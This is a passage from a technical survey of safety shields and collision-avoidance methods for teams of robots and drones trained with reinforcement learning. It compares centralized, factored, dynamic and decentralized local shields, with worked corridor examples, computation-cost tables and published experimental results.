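| Grid, two robots | 5 | 3,456 | 18 minutes |
| Warehouse, three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Warehouse, three drones | 5 | about 750,000 | 3 hours 43 minutes |

The warehouse game with b = 2 has 68 variables, which allow about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations if each is a yes-or-no value. Only 41,544 states are reachable. The game is this small because the shield works with whole trajectories, so it does not have to follow each drone from cell to cell.

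The researchers ran the shielded drones in Gazebo, a physics simulator, using the robot software framework ROS. They published a video but no collision counts, so the warehouse case mainly shows that the shield can be computed.

Brorholt and colleagues point out that the approach assumes a deterministic environment and a predefined rule for which actions are valid, so the shield does not model how the robots move. It still looks ahead through the rule's memory, as the charging example shows. But it takes the distance between two drones from their precomputed trajectories, so its distances are wrong if a gust pushes a drone off its trajectory.

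### What a centralized shield needs from the team

The robots do not have to know anything about each other's plans, and none of them has to store the shield. Instead, the design relies on a central computer and its connections:

- The computer needs the current state of every robot, or at least the observations that the rule uses, such as d in the corridor.
- It needs every robot's chosen action before any robot moves.
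- Its reply has to reach every robot within the same step, and the robots have to obey it. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a drone at 5 m/s flies half a meter in that time.

The computer is also a single point of failure, so if it crashes, the whole team loses its protection at once. In the corridor, each robot could stop when it receives no reply, because (stay, stay) is safe whenever the robots are in different cells. Drones in flight cannot stop instantly, so their shield would have to be more restrictive and allow only joint actions after which all of them can still brake without colliding.

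Brorholt and colleagues think this much coordination is often unrealistic. It is reasonable in an indoor arena where cameras track every drone and one computer already sends all the commands. It also suits a warehouse where a dispatcher approves each task, because the shield then has seconds rather than milliseconds to respond. Outdoors, drones can fly out of radio range, and drones from different operators could share a central shield only if each operator let the same computer override its aircraft.

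## Factored shields that each guard one region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues got past the two-robot limit by dividing the map into blocks and computing a separate shield for each. Each factored shield guards whichever robots are in its block, so a robot that crosses the map passes from one shield to the next.

The engineer computes all the shields before the robots start. Each shield comes from a safety game like the central one, but the game covers only the cells of one block and a fixed maximum number of robots, called the block's capacity. Any robot can take any of the block's places, so the shield stays the same when different robots arrive.

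### Joining and leaving

A move across a border concerns two shields. The old block's shield receives it as the action "leave", and the new block's shield receives it as "join". Each step has three phases:

1. **Factorization.** The program looks up each robot's block. If the robot's chosen action would take it across a border, the program assigns the robot to both shields and renames the action.
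2. **Shielding.** Each shield checks the joint action of its robots, including any that ask to join. It replaces unsafe actions with a default safe action, such as "stay".
3. **Coordination.** A robot crosses only if the old shield accepts "leave" and the new one accepts "join". Otherwise it gets the default action.

As with the central shield, a robot receives a penalty when its action changes.

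In the six-cell corridor, one shield guards cells 1 to 3 and another guards cells 4 to 6. Suppose blue is in cell 3 and stays there, while orange is in cell 4 and tries to move left. The first shield receives the joint action (stay, join), which would put both robots in cell 3, so it changes "join" to "stay". The second shield receives only orange's request to leave and accepts it. Since the two outputs conflict, the program keeps orange in cell 4.

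### Why a refused crossing is safe

A shield could cause a collision by approving a robot's departure and letting another robot into its cell too early. Suppose a third robot, green, is in cell 5 and is trying to follow orange into cell 4. If the second shield's game treated orange's departure as certain, the shield would let green move, and green would hit orange if the first shield blocked the crossing. The game therefore treats "leave" as a move that may fail, so green has to wait until orange has gone.

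The safety proof by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues considers three cases. If no robot asks to cross, each shield keeps its own block safe. If both shields accept a crossing, it is safe in both blocks. If the destination block's shield refuses, the robot stays where it is, and its current block's shield already accounts for that outcome.

The same precaution prevents robots from swapping places across a border. If the blue and orange robots try to swap, each shield has to account for the possibility that its own robot fails to leave, so it rejects the other robot's request to join.

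The first case assumes that robots in different blocks cannot endanger each other while they stay there. This is true if the rule forbids sharing a cell, but not if it requires robots to be at least two cells apart. If the blue robot is in cell 3 and the orange robot is in cell 4, they break the distance rule, but neither shield observes both of them. Each shield would also have to observe a strip beyond its border to enforce this rule.

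### Vehicles that cannot stop within one step

The default action "stay" is safe only if the robot can stop within one step. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields on simulated particles with momentum. The actions set the particles' acceleration, so a particle that chose "stay" kept moving at its old velocity. Xiao et al. added a "brake" action, which needs more distance to stop a particle at higher speeds.

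A quadrotor flying at 5 m/s and braking at 3.6 m/s² needs about 3.5 m and 1.4 seconds to stop, or 14 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the next region's shield denied entry only when the quadrotor reached the border, the quadrotor could not stop in time. It therefore has to treat the border as a geofence until that shield permits entry.

The size of the blocks then limits the drone's speed. In the one-dimensional fence example, a drone flying at speed 3 needs three more cells to stop. In a block three cells wide, it has at most two cells ahead of it after it enters, so it can never safely fly at speed 3, even if the airspace is empty. The blocks would have to be at least four cells wide to allow that speed. The drone could instead request entry to several blocks in advance, but their shields would have to reserve space for it.

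A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its default action must be a holding pattern. At 20 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, it flies a circle about 141 m wide in 22 seconds. The shield would have to keep such a circle free for every aircraft that might be refused entry.

Aircraft can also avoid some refusals by adjusting their arrival times. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025) adapts protocols from Ethernet networks and operating systems so that aircraft can take turns at corridor intersections by changing their speed and timing. A shield would still need a safe default action in case an aircraft missed its turn.

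### Collisions and extra steps

ElSayed-Aly's group first tested shields that each guarded a 3 × 3 block, using the same four maps and learning algorithm as for the centralized shield. With two robots on each map, the factored shields also prevented all collisions, but the robots took more steps on average to reach their targets, partly because they had to wait at borders.

| Map | Steps with centralized shield | Steps with factored shields | Increase |
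|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 7.03 | 7.31 | 4% |
| Pentagon | 12.08 | 13.20 | 9% |
| MIT | 28.38 | 29.96 | 6% |
| SUNY | 11.97 | 14.02 | 17% |

These are averages over ten runs, so chance may explain part of the smaller differences.

The second test used four particles, too many for the group's centralized shield. The particles moved on a grid of positions 0.1 apart, and each shield guarded a block of 5 × 5 positions. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded particles had about 207 collisions in the "cross" layout and 14,419 in the "antipodal" layout. With factored shields, they had no collisions in either layout but earned less reward in the antipodal one. Each shield in the study took less than two minutes to compute.

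### Capacity and team size

The amount of computation needed to build a factored shield depends on the capacity of its block, not on the size of the team. Suppose a map of 15 × 15 cells is divided into 25 blocks of 3 × 3. In each block's game, a robot is in one of nine cells or outside the block, and it has five ordinary actions plus "join" and "leave". A block with capacity c therefore has at most (10 × 7)ᶜ combinations of positions and actions.

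| Capacity | Combinations per block | Combinations in 25 blocks | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,900 | 122,500 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 343,000 | 8.6 million | 9 seconds |
| 4 | 24 million | 600 million | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 460 years |

A centralized shield for eight robots on this map would have to cover about 2.6 × 10²⁴ combinations. With a capacity of 2, the factored shields cover 122,500, whether the team has eight robots or thirty. But if all eight robots may gather in one block, that block's shield needs a capacity of 8 and takes far too much computation. Brorholt and colleagues object that the method relies on very few robots ever interacting and otherwise saves little computation.

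The engineer can keep the capacity low and have each shield refuse robots once its block is full. This is safe, but it can leave robots waiting forever. Suppose two adjacent blocks have a capacity of 2, both are full, and one robot in each is trying to enter the other. Each shield refuses the newcomer because the robot in its own block might not leave. Both robots then wait until one of them changes its plan or another robot leaves.

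### Waiting at borders and choosing the blocks

Robots may also have to wait when the blocks are nearly empty. In the corridor, a centralized shield would let orange and green move left together if cell 3 were free, because it could verify that orange was able to leave. The factored shield makes green wait a step. Xiao and colleagues criticize this delay, which occurs because neighboring shields share too little information. They propose temporarily merging the shields of nearby robots, which removes the border between those shields. In their tests on grid maps, robots with merging shields needed fewer steps than robots with factored shields.

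Larger blocks also reduce waiting because robots cross fewer borders. On the 15 × 15 map, a robot that flies straight across passes four borders with 3 × 3 blocks but two with 5 × 5 blocks. However, at a capacity of 2, the larger blocks have about 298,000 combinations in total instead of 122,500. They are also more likely to contain three or more robots at once, so they may need a higher capacity.

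Xiao and colleagues add that factored shields cannot handle unbounded space, because the engineer must compute shields for the whole space in advance. This limitation matters less for drones inside a keep-in geofence, although a large area still needs many blocks.

ElSayed-Aly's group drew their blocks by hand, using their knowledge of each problem, and left automatic division for future work. The placement of borders matters because a border in a busy doorway causes more waiting than one in an open area. A project at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute is studying airspace sectors that adapt to traffic, aiming to reduce the workload in each. If shields used such sectors, they would need updating whenever a border moved.

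### Sectors for urban air traffic

Air traffic control also divides airspace into sectors and hands aircraft over at their borders. *Decentralized Control Synthesis for Air Traffic Management in Urban Air Mobility* (Bharadwaj, Carr and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar system for air taxis and cargo aircraft in cities. Each sector has a controller, called a vertihub, that oversees several vertiports, where aircraft take off and land. Earlier work had computed a shield for each sector, but only for specific safety rules such as minimum separation. The newer controllers also ensure that aircraft make progress.

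An aircraft that reaches a sector asks to land or pass through. The controller either grants the request or tells the aircraft to loiter and ask again. Neighboring sectors overlap, and aircraft wait in the overlap, so they do not have to stop at a border. Their energy is limited, however, so the controller has to obey two rules:

- The sector never contains more than N aircraft.
- The controller grants every request in less than T steps.

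The second rule prevents the endless wait between two full blocks. A controller can follow this rule only if its neighbors accept departing aircraft in time, so neighboring controllers guarantee each other a maximum delay. Vertiports similarly guarantee to clear a landing place within K steps. If no controller can meet its guarantees, the computation fails before any aircraft takes off.

The engineers chose these limits by hand, and a bad choice can make the computation fail even though other limits would work. For example, a sector with many neighbors may be unable to guarantee quick passage. *Minimum-Violation Traffic Management for Urban Air Mobility* (Bharadwaj, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that violates the rules as little as possible.

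Heavy demand can also make it impossible to guarantee progress. The hub controller in *Near-Optimal Reactive Synthesis Incorporating Runtime Information* (2020) guarantees that every aircraft will eventually receive permission to land only if the number of current requests always stays below a limit R.

The vertihub's game records how many aircraft are in the sector and how long any have been waiting, but not their positions. The time needed to compute a controller therefore does not depend on the number of aircraft in the simulation, but it grows exponentially with the number of vertiports.

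| Vertiports in the sector | States in the vertihub controller | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21,000 | 23 seconds |
| 4 | 2.7 million | 21 minutes |
| 5 | 340 million | 4 hours |

The demand data for the simulations contained 1,000 vertiports, which would need 200 sectors at five vertiports per sector. Each sector's computation is independent once the promises are fixed, so computers could process the sectors in parallel.

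Leaving out positions makes large networks feasible, but it also means the controller cannot check the distance between two aircraft. The limit N only prevents crowding, so another system has to keep aircraft apart within a sector. A factored shield does check positions, which is why its game grows quickly with capacity.

Aircraft can also be delayed at the borders between sectors. In one simulation with closely linked sectors, aircraft could enter the top sector only after those in the middle one had moved on. In another layout, doubling the number of sectors reduced the average waiting time by about 3 percent, but Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that more sectors do not always help.

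### What the robots and shields must agree on

ElSayed-Aly's algorithm handles all robots and shields in one procedure. If the shields ran on separate regional computers, each robot would communicate with its block's shield instead of one central computer, but the other requirements would be the same as for a centralized shield. To cross a border, a robot would also send its request to the next block's shield, and the two shields would have to agree on an answer within the same step.

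If one regional computer fails, only the robots in its block lose their protection. Neighboring shields can stop more robots from entering that block.

The sector design allows more time for an answer because aircraft can loiter while they wait. It also suits an airspace with several service providers, none of which is likely to observe or control every aircraft. But the providers must still agree on maximum delays and keep to them. *Decentralized autonomous traffic management through corridor networks* (Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan, 2026) studies an alternative in which aircraft coordinate using only what they can observe of nearby traffic.

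## Shields recomputed during flight

Factored shields make robots wait at borders that an engineer fixed before takeoff. Several other designs do most of their safety computation in flight, and only for the situations the robots could meet in the next few steps. Unlike factored shields, they also work in unbounded airspace. But the computation has to finish in time, and a short look-ahead can miss a danger just beyond it.

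### Shields that merge and split

Xiao and colleagues start with one dynamic shield per robot, which covers the states that the robot can reach in the next k steps. At each step, their program does three things:

1. It sorts the robots into groups, for example by distance.
2. It computes new shields where necessary. Robots that have come together get one merged shield, and robots that have moved apart get smaller ones. A group also gets a new shield when the old one expires or a robot is about to leave the states it covers.
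3. Each shield checks its group's joint action and replaces unsafe actions.

The program computes a shield by solving a safety game that ends after k steps. A robot that can stay or move to one of four neighboring grid cells can be in any of 5 cells after one step and 13 after two, however large the map is. A three-step game for g robots therefore has at most (1 + 5ᵍ + 13ᵍ) × 5ᵍ combinations of positions and joint actions.

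| Robots in the group | Combinations | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,875 | 0.005 seconds |
| 3 | 290,375 | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 18 million | 18 seconds |
| 8 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10 years |

The amount of computation no longer depends on the size of the map, but it still grows exponentially with the number of robots in the group. Xiao and colleagues did not analyze the computing time, which they say depends heavily on the program that solves the game.

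The shields were tested on the particles with momentum and a brake action from the previous section. In the "spread" task, the robots cooperate to reach their targets without colliding. In the "adversary" task, all the robots try to reach the same target, and three quarters of them also try to trick the rest. The policies came from MADDPG, an algorithm that trains the robots together but lets each act on its own afterward. The table compares dynamic shields with a crash penalty and with control barrier functions.

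| Task | Robots | Collisions with penalty | Reward with penalty | Reward with barrier functions | Reward with dynamic shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | 1.3 | −84 | −75 | −77 |
| Spread | 8 | 10.0 | −119 | −118 | −112 |
| Spread | 12 | 38.2 | −141 | −138 | −129 |
| Adversary | 4 | 1.1 | −30 | −23 | −25 |
| Adversary | 8 | 6.8 | −5 | −2 | −1 |
| Adversary | 12 | 43.5 | 16 | 18 | 21 |

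Dynamic shields and barrier functions both prevented all collisions. With 12 robots, the shielded teams earned 9 more points than the teams with barrier functions in one task and 3 more in the other. Rewards varied by about 8 to 11 points between test runs, so these differences are weak evidence that the shields interfere less.

In these tests, the shields used the correct equations of motion. In another test, the researchers removed the brake action and replaced these equations with a small neural network, trained on 300,000 sample runs to predict each robot's next position. They report a "safety rate" above 90 percent with four to eight robots. The paper's formula for this rate gives the fraction of steps with a collision. The reported values must be one minus this fraction, since they fall as robots are added. Up to one step in ten could therefore include a collision. Because the researchers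 made both changes at once, the test does not show which one caused the collisions.

### When k steps are too few

Like the short look-ahead in the fence example, a k-step shield can approve a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Suppose a drone in a narrow corridor flies at 6 m/s toward an obstacle 4.2 m away and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 6²/(2 × 4) = 4.5 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle. A shield that looks 1 second ahead calculates that the braking drone covers

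6 × 1 − ½ × 4 × 1² = 4.0 m

in that time, and it classifies the state as safe. After that second, the drone is 0.2 m from the obstacle and still moving at 2 m/s, which takes another 0.5 m to stop.

In a k-step game, the fixed-point computation stops deleting states after k rounds, so any state that a later round would delete stays in the region and counts as safe. Xiao and colleagues prove that every robot always has a shield covering at least its next k steps, but they do not prove that the next game will have a winning region. The brake in their tests was strong, which may be why this gap in the guarantee caused no collisions.

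One remedy is a longer horizon. A drone that can stop in 1.5 seconds needs a look-ahead of at least 1.5 seconds, because any obstacle within its braking distance then shows up in the game. The other remedy is a terminal safe set T, a set of states in which the robots can stay safe forever. The game then has to end in T:

V₀ = T

Vⱼ₊₁ = { s in F : some action a has succ(s, a) ⊆ Vⱼ }

F is again the set of states that obey the rule, and Vⱼ is the set of states from which the robots can safely reach T in j steps. The sets Vⱼ all lie inside the true winning region W and grow as the horizon gets longer. The ordinary k-step game starts from F instead of T, so its sets contain W and shrink toward it.

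The choice of T affects how fast the drone can fly. If T contains only hovering states in free space, a 1-second horizon limits the drone to 4 m/s, since it cannot stop from a higher speed within that second. The drone can fly faster if T contains every state with enough distance left to brake. The shield would still reject the example above, because the drone has 0.2 m left after one second and needs 0.5 m.

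The distance at which shields merge has to allow for braking too. Two drones flying toward each other at 6 m/s each need 9 m between them to stop. If the program regroups them every 0.1 seconds, they can come 1.2 m closer before the next check. Their shields therefore have to merge when the drones are at least 10.2 m apart, or the merged game may start from a state in which the shield can no longer guarantee that they avoid a collision.

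### Testing a fallback before each action

Model predictive shielding replaces the game with a simulation. Before each action, the program simulates one step of the learned policy, then a fallback maneuver such as braking to a standstill. It accepts the action only if the fallback ends in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the robot starts the fallback immediately. This is safe because the program confirmed at the previous step that the fallback would work from the robot's current state.

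For a team, the simplest version makes every robot fall back as soon as one is in danger. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, instead choose which robots fall back. With n robots there are 2ⁿ possible choices, so their program uses a greedy search:

1. It assumes that every robot follows its learned policy for the next step.
2. It simulates that step and then lets all robots fall back. If every robot reaches a standstill without a collision, the team carries out the step.
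3. Otherwise, it switches the robots that failed to their fallback and repeats the simulation, because a braking robot can get in another's way.
4. If a simulation fails without identifying any new robots to switch, all robots fall back.

For example, suppose the middle robot of three is about to hit an obstacle, so the program makes it brake. The next simulation shows that the robot on the right would now hit the middle one, so the program makes that robot brake too. The third simulation succeeds, so the robot on the left keeps following its learned policy.

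The search needs at most n + 1 simulations, which is 21 for 20 robots, compared with about a million possible choices. However, it can stop more robots than necessary. If two drones are about to collide in a doorway, both fail the simulation and brake, whereas a centralized shield would need to stop only one if the other could continue safely.

The simulations look ahead up to 120 steps of 0.025 seconds, or 3 seconds. The robots in the tests have a top speed of 3 and a maximum deceleration of 1, so they need 3 seconds to stop from full speed. The look-ahead is long enough to avoid the gap in the braking example.

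Zhang and colleagues ran 500 simulated episodes for each combination of three or four robots with three or four obstacles. With four of each, the unshielded robots stayed safe less than half the time, although their training included a collision penalty. Neither the greedy nor the simplest version of the shield allowed any collisions. Robots with the greedy version reached their targets far more often than those with the simplest, in many cases about ten times as often. Teams of three with the greedy version reached their targets almost as often as unshielded teams, but teams of four did so much less often, probably because the robots had to brake for each other more.

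The safety proof assumes that the robots start at rest in a safe arrangement, that the program observes every robot and obstacle exactly, and that the simulation predicts the robots' motion without error. A quadrotor would have to start in a hover, and a gust could push it off the simulated path. The proof does not guarantee progress, so two robots can stop in front of each other and stay there.

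### Replanning in order of priority

Robots can also resolve conflicts themselves if they share their plans. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues give each robot a program that can change only that robot's path. Robots form a communication group if they are within a set distance of each other or linked by a chain of neighbors. Each robot tells its group where it intends to go in the next ℓ steps.

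If two of these paths conflict, the lowest-priority robot replans first. It searches a graph in which each node pairs a cell with a time, and avoids the nodes that higher-priority robots will occupy. If a conflict remains, the other robots replan in turn. When a robot reaches its target, its priority drops below that of the robots it has met that are still travelling.

When a robot has no free route, it looks for the shortest path to an empty cell, and every robot along this path moves one step forward to make room. Only the robot with the highest priority does not have to move. In one simulation, nine drones filled a 3 × 3 square, and the middle one got out because the others made way.

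Because the priorities rotate, each of n robots reaches its target after at most n²ℓ steps. The proof assumes that a robot can wait in any cell and that blocking one link between two cells never cuts the map in two. The six-cell corridor fails the second condition because blocking any link would divide it.

Each robot's computing time grows at most with the square of the number of robots. It did not depend on the size of the map, with three robots taking the same time on 25 cells as on 2,500. The next table gives total times per detected conflict on a grid of 2,500 cells, with ℓ = 10.

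| Robots | Best case | Worst case, when all robots replan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 40 | 1.6 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 60 | 1.7 seconds | 102 seconds |

These times come from a Python program on an ordinary processor, so faster software could reduce them. The worst case is long because the robots replan one after another. That delay would be acceptable for a team that can hover while it waits, but not for drones approaching each other at speed.

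The basic safety rule in these experiments forbids two robots from sharing a cell but allows them to swap cells, which would make real robots collide. A separate test in the Gazebo simulator used a stricter rule that kept eight drones at least two cells apart, which also prevents swaps.

A learned policy that chooses one action at a time has no path to share. To share one, it would first have to predict its own next ℓ actions, and the other robots would be relying on that prediction and on messages that may be out of date.

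### Correcting the plans of single-drone policies

Researchers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) built two planners for teams of drones. The later one is the planner by Safaoui and colleagues from the section on wind. In both, a single-drone policy learns only to avoid fixed obstacles, and a central computer changes the drones' commands during flight as little as possible to keep them apart. The policy does not need retraining when the team grows.

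The central computer minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the drones' commands. The rule "stay at least 2r apart", for drones of radius r, would make this hard to solve because the solver would have to choose on which side each pair passes. The planners replace it with

z · (pᵢ − pⱼ) ≥ 2r

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the positions of two drones and z is a fixed direction of length 1 from drone j toward drone i. This condition is stricter than necessary, but it is linear, so the whole task becomes a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

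In *Safe multi-agent motion planning via filtered reinforcement learning*, Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues (2022) flew six Crazyflie drones at the same height in a 3 × 3 m area. The program covered the next 2 seconds of flight and always finished within the 0.1 seconds between commands. In one typical flight, the drones reached their targets in 27 seconds. They took 60 seconds when a simple controller that headed straight for the target replaced the learned policy.

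They also simulated 500 random starting arrangements. No drone collided, but the team completed its task in only 80.6 percent of cases. In the rest, the drones blocked each other and stopped making progress. The safety proof assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution. This held in the simulations, but the paper does not prove it.

The second planner, by Safaoui and colleagues, accounts for random errors in motion and position measurements. It limits each pair of drones to a collision risk of 1 percent over the next ten steps by allowing 0.1 percent per step. For normally distributed errors, this adds a margin of about 3.1 standard deviations to the required separation.

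The planner looks only 1 second ahead, but its terminal constraints allow at most a 10 percent chance that a drone ends the plan in a state from which a collision is unavoidable. These constraints serve the same purpose as the terminal safe set in the braking example, although the calculation ignores random errors after the first second. In 100 simulations, they raised the success rate from 92 to 99 percent. The median of the smallest distance between any two drones rose from 0.27 to 0.32 m, and the median flight became shorter. Failures included collisions and numerical problems in the solver.

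The learned policy also helped the solver, because its predicted paths supply the directions z for each future step and so provide a sensible guess about which way the drones will pass each other. An ordinary planner without the learned policy succeeded in only 55 percent of the simulations, and in none with the terminal constraints.

With six real Crazyflies, each calculation took 0.05 seconds on average and always less than 0.06. In simulations with 2 to 24 drones, computing time increased only moderately with the number of drones. For these simulations, the group reduced each drone's radius from 10 cm to 1 cm and made the random errors smaller, so the result does not show whether 24 full-sized drones could fly safely in the same space.

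### Barrier functions for large teams

Control barrier functions are the main alternative for large teams. A barrier function h is zero or positive in safe states, and the controller may use only controls that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This keeps h from falling below zero. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) assumes that a robot's safety depends only on neighbors within a fixed radius, so the whole team is safe if every such neighborhood is. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) use a neural network that treats the robots as nodes in a graph, and prove that a single valid barrier function can protect a team of any size. They tested the method on a swarm of real drones that exchanged positions and docked on a moving target. Because the controls that are safe for one robot still depend on what its neighbors do,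 *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) trains a second network to choose controls from local information. The safety proof requires the barrier condition to hold everywhere, but training only makes violations small on the sampled states. In *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026) handle still larger swarms by describing the swarm as a probability distribution over space and constraining that distribution. *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends this kind of model to robots that control their acceleration, as drones approximately do. However, limiting a swarm's density does not by itself keep every pair of drones apart.

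### When all the robots gather

These designs save computation mainly because few robots interact at once. The table shows what each design requires the robots to share and what happens when all n robots come together.

| Design | What the robots must share | Computation when all gather | Likely effect on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic shields | states and chosen actions within each group | exponential in n | one centralized shield, which may come too late |
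| MAMPS | exact states and policies of the whole team | at most n + 1 simulations | all robots may brake and stay stopped |
| Replanning by priority | paths for the next ℓ steps and progress flags within each group | up to n² per robot, one robot after another | only the robot with the highest priority is sure to keep its path |
| MERL planners | states and planned paths of the whole team, sent to one computer | one quadratic program with about n² constraints | drones may block each other, or the program may have no solution |
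| Graph barrier functions | what each robot observes within a fixed radius | grows with the number of neighbors | the network may face denser crowds than in training |

A limit on group size would keep dynamic shields computable, but a robot approaching a full group would have to wait outside it, as at the border of a full block, and would need enough room to stop. Communication groups are harder to limit because they also form through chains of neighbors. Sixty drones in a line, each within range of the next, form a single group even if the end drones are far apart.

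## Local shields that run without communication

Most of the team shields described so far need the planned actions of several robots before any of them moves. A local shield gives its own robot a list of allowed actions, and the robot picks from the list without any communication about what the others will pick.

### One list per robot

The two drones at the doorway each choose 0 (wait) or 1 (fly through):

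| | Drone 2 chooses 0 | Drone 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 chooses 0 | safe | safe |
| Drone 1 chooses 1 | safe | collision |

A centralized shield allows all three safe joint actions, but local lists cannot, because the drones could collide if both lists contained 1. The combinations that a pair of lists permits form a product set, U₁ × U₂. Two product sets are safe and as large as possible:

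- {0, 1} × {0}, where drone 1 may fly and drone 2 always waits
- {0} × {0, 1}, where drone 2 may fly and drone 1 always waits

Each pair of lists keeps two of the three safe joint actions, and the engineer has to design the two lists together. The engineer fixes the right of way for each state before the flight, though it can differ between states. Where drone 1 has the right of way, drone 2 waits even if drone 1 does not fly. Guarantees between the robots about how each will act can recover some of the lost joint actions.

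Local lists can exclude more safe joint actions as the team grows. If n drones share the doorway and only one may fly at a time, a centralized shield allows n + 1 joint actions, while local lists allow only two. The loss is larger if each robot chooses 0 or 1 and an even number of robots must choose 1. Eight robots then have 128 safe joint actions, but changing any single robot's choice breaks the rule, so every safe product set contains only one joint action.

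### Splitting a centralized shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), compute local shields by splitting a centralized one. For each state of the centralized shield and each observation, their algorithm does the following:

1. It picks any safe joint action and starts each robot's list with that robot's part of it.
2. It takes one further action of one robot and combines it with everything on the other robots' lists.
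3. It adds the action if all these combinations are safe and every robot can still work out the shield's next state. Otherwise, it rejects the action.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for all remaining actions of all robots.

Suppose blue is in cell 3 of the six-cell corridor and orange is in cell 4. Six of their nine joint actions are safe. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm proceeds like this:

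| Action considered | New joint actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue left | (left, stay) | added |
| Blue right | (right, stay) | rejected |
| Orange left | (stay, left), (left, left) | rejected |
| Orange right | (stay, right), (left, right) | added |

Blue may now stay or move left, and orange may stay or move right. These lists keep four of the six safe joint actions. The robots can no longer move in the same direction, because each can safely move toward the other only if the other moves away. Starting from (right, right) would allow blue all three actions but force orange to move right, keeping only three joint actions.

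The condition about the shield's next state matters when the shield has memory. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, several agents each control a valve and observe the flow through every valve. An open valve may by chance let no water through, so the other agents cannot always tell whether it is open. If the shield's next state depends on the valve's setting, they no longer know which lists apply. The algorithm rejects actions that would create this ambiguity.

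The algorithm finds local shields whenever a centralized shield exists, provided that the robots all compute the same observation and can physically attempt every joint action in every state. In the worst case, each list contains a single action. The local shields are as permissive as possible if the centralized shield's safe joint actions already form product sets and cause no ambiguity. Otherwise, they may be less permissive, depending on the starting action and the order of the candidates.

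### Cost and results of splitting

Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two robots that learned independently, on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly's group had used. One shield served all four maps because it used only the robots' relative position. Computing the centralized shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

In a second task, two particles with momentum had to reach a target arrangement without colliding or moving more than 10 units apart along either axis. The shield observed only relative positions, but it kept track of how they changed to work out the relative speed. The learned policies did not have this memory. The last two rows of the table come from runs in which the policies also observed only positions and started from random arrangements.

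| Measure | Centralized | Local | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint actions allowed on the grid maps, out of 25 | 23.30 | 22.07 | 25 |
| Joint actions allowed in the particle task, out of 25 | 21.67 | 20.81 | 25 |
| Average reward in the particle task | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 |
| Violations in 100 test episodes of the particle task | 0 | 0 | 115.7 |

On the grid maps, neither kind of shield consistently earned more reward, and neither allowed a collision.

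The local shields allow about 5 percent fewer joint actions on the grid maps, but this is an average over all shield states, including many where the robots are too far apart to collide. The losses occur where the robots are close together, as in the corridor. A team that spends most of its time in a crowded doorway would lose much more than 5 percent of its joint actions.

The guarantee again depends on the model. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their environment models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones.

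### When robots observe different things

Real robots rarely all observe the same things. For example, a drone behind a building may not see a neighbor that another drone sees. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the method to such cases.

If a robot's observation o fits several states, its list must be safe in all of them. Let Uᵢ(q) be the list chosen for robot i in state q. The robot's actual list is then

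listᵢ(o) = the actions that are in Uᵢ(q) for every state q in which robot i may observe o

This list can be empty. Suppose two robots must choose the same number in state s₀ and different numbers in state s₁, and only robot 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer makes robot 1 always choose 0, robot 2 must choose 0 in s₀ and 1 in s₁, but it can't tell which state it is in. If the designer instead makes robot 2 always choose 0, robot 1 can choose 0 in s₀ and 1 in s₁.

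The choice of product set in one state therefore affects what is possible in others. With two candidates in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose. Melcer and colleagues leave the search to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. They state three conditions:

- In every state, the team uses exactly one of the largest safe product sets.
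- If the set chosen for a state leaves out an action of some robot, that action is missing from the robot's list for every observation it might make there.
- Every list contains at least one action.

Any solution to the conditions gives safe local shields. Shields may still exist when the solver finds no solution, because the conditions cover every state the team could reach, including states that the shields would have kept it out of. Some incompleteness is unavoidable because no algorithm can solve the general problem.

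### Remembering past observations

A memoryless shield uses only the current observation, which is not enough for some problems. For example, suppose a robot in a two-cell corridor must move at every step and cannot sense which cell it is in. Only "right" is safe in the left cell, and only "left" is safe in the right cell. A memoryless shield must allow the same actions in both cells, but no action is safe in both. If the robot knows where it started, it can count its steps to work out which cell it is in and which action is safe.

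Momentum causes a similar problem. A drone drifting sideways in a narrow aisle may have to accelerate in the opposite direction, but its current position alone does not show which way it is drifting. Two successive positions do. In the particle task with positions only, the SAT method failed without memory and succeeded when each list could depend on both the current and previous observations.

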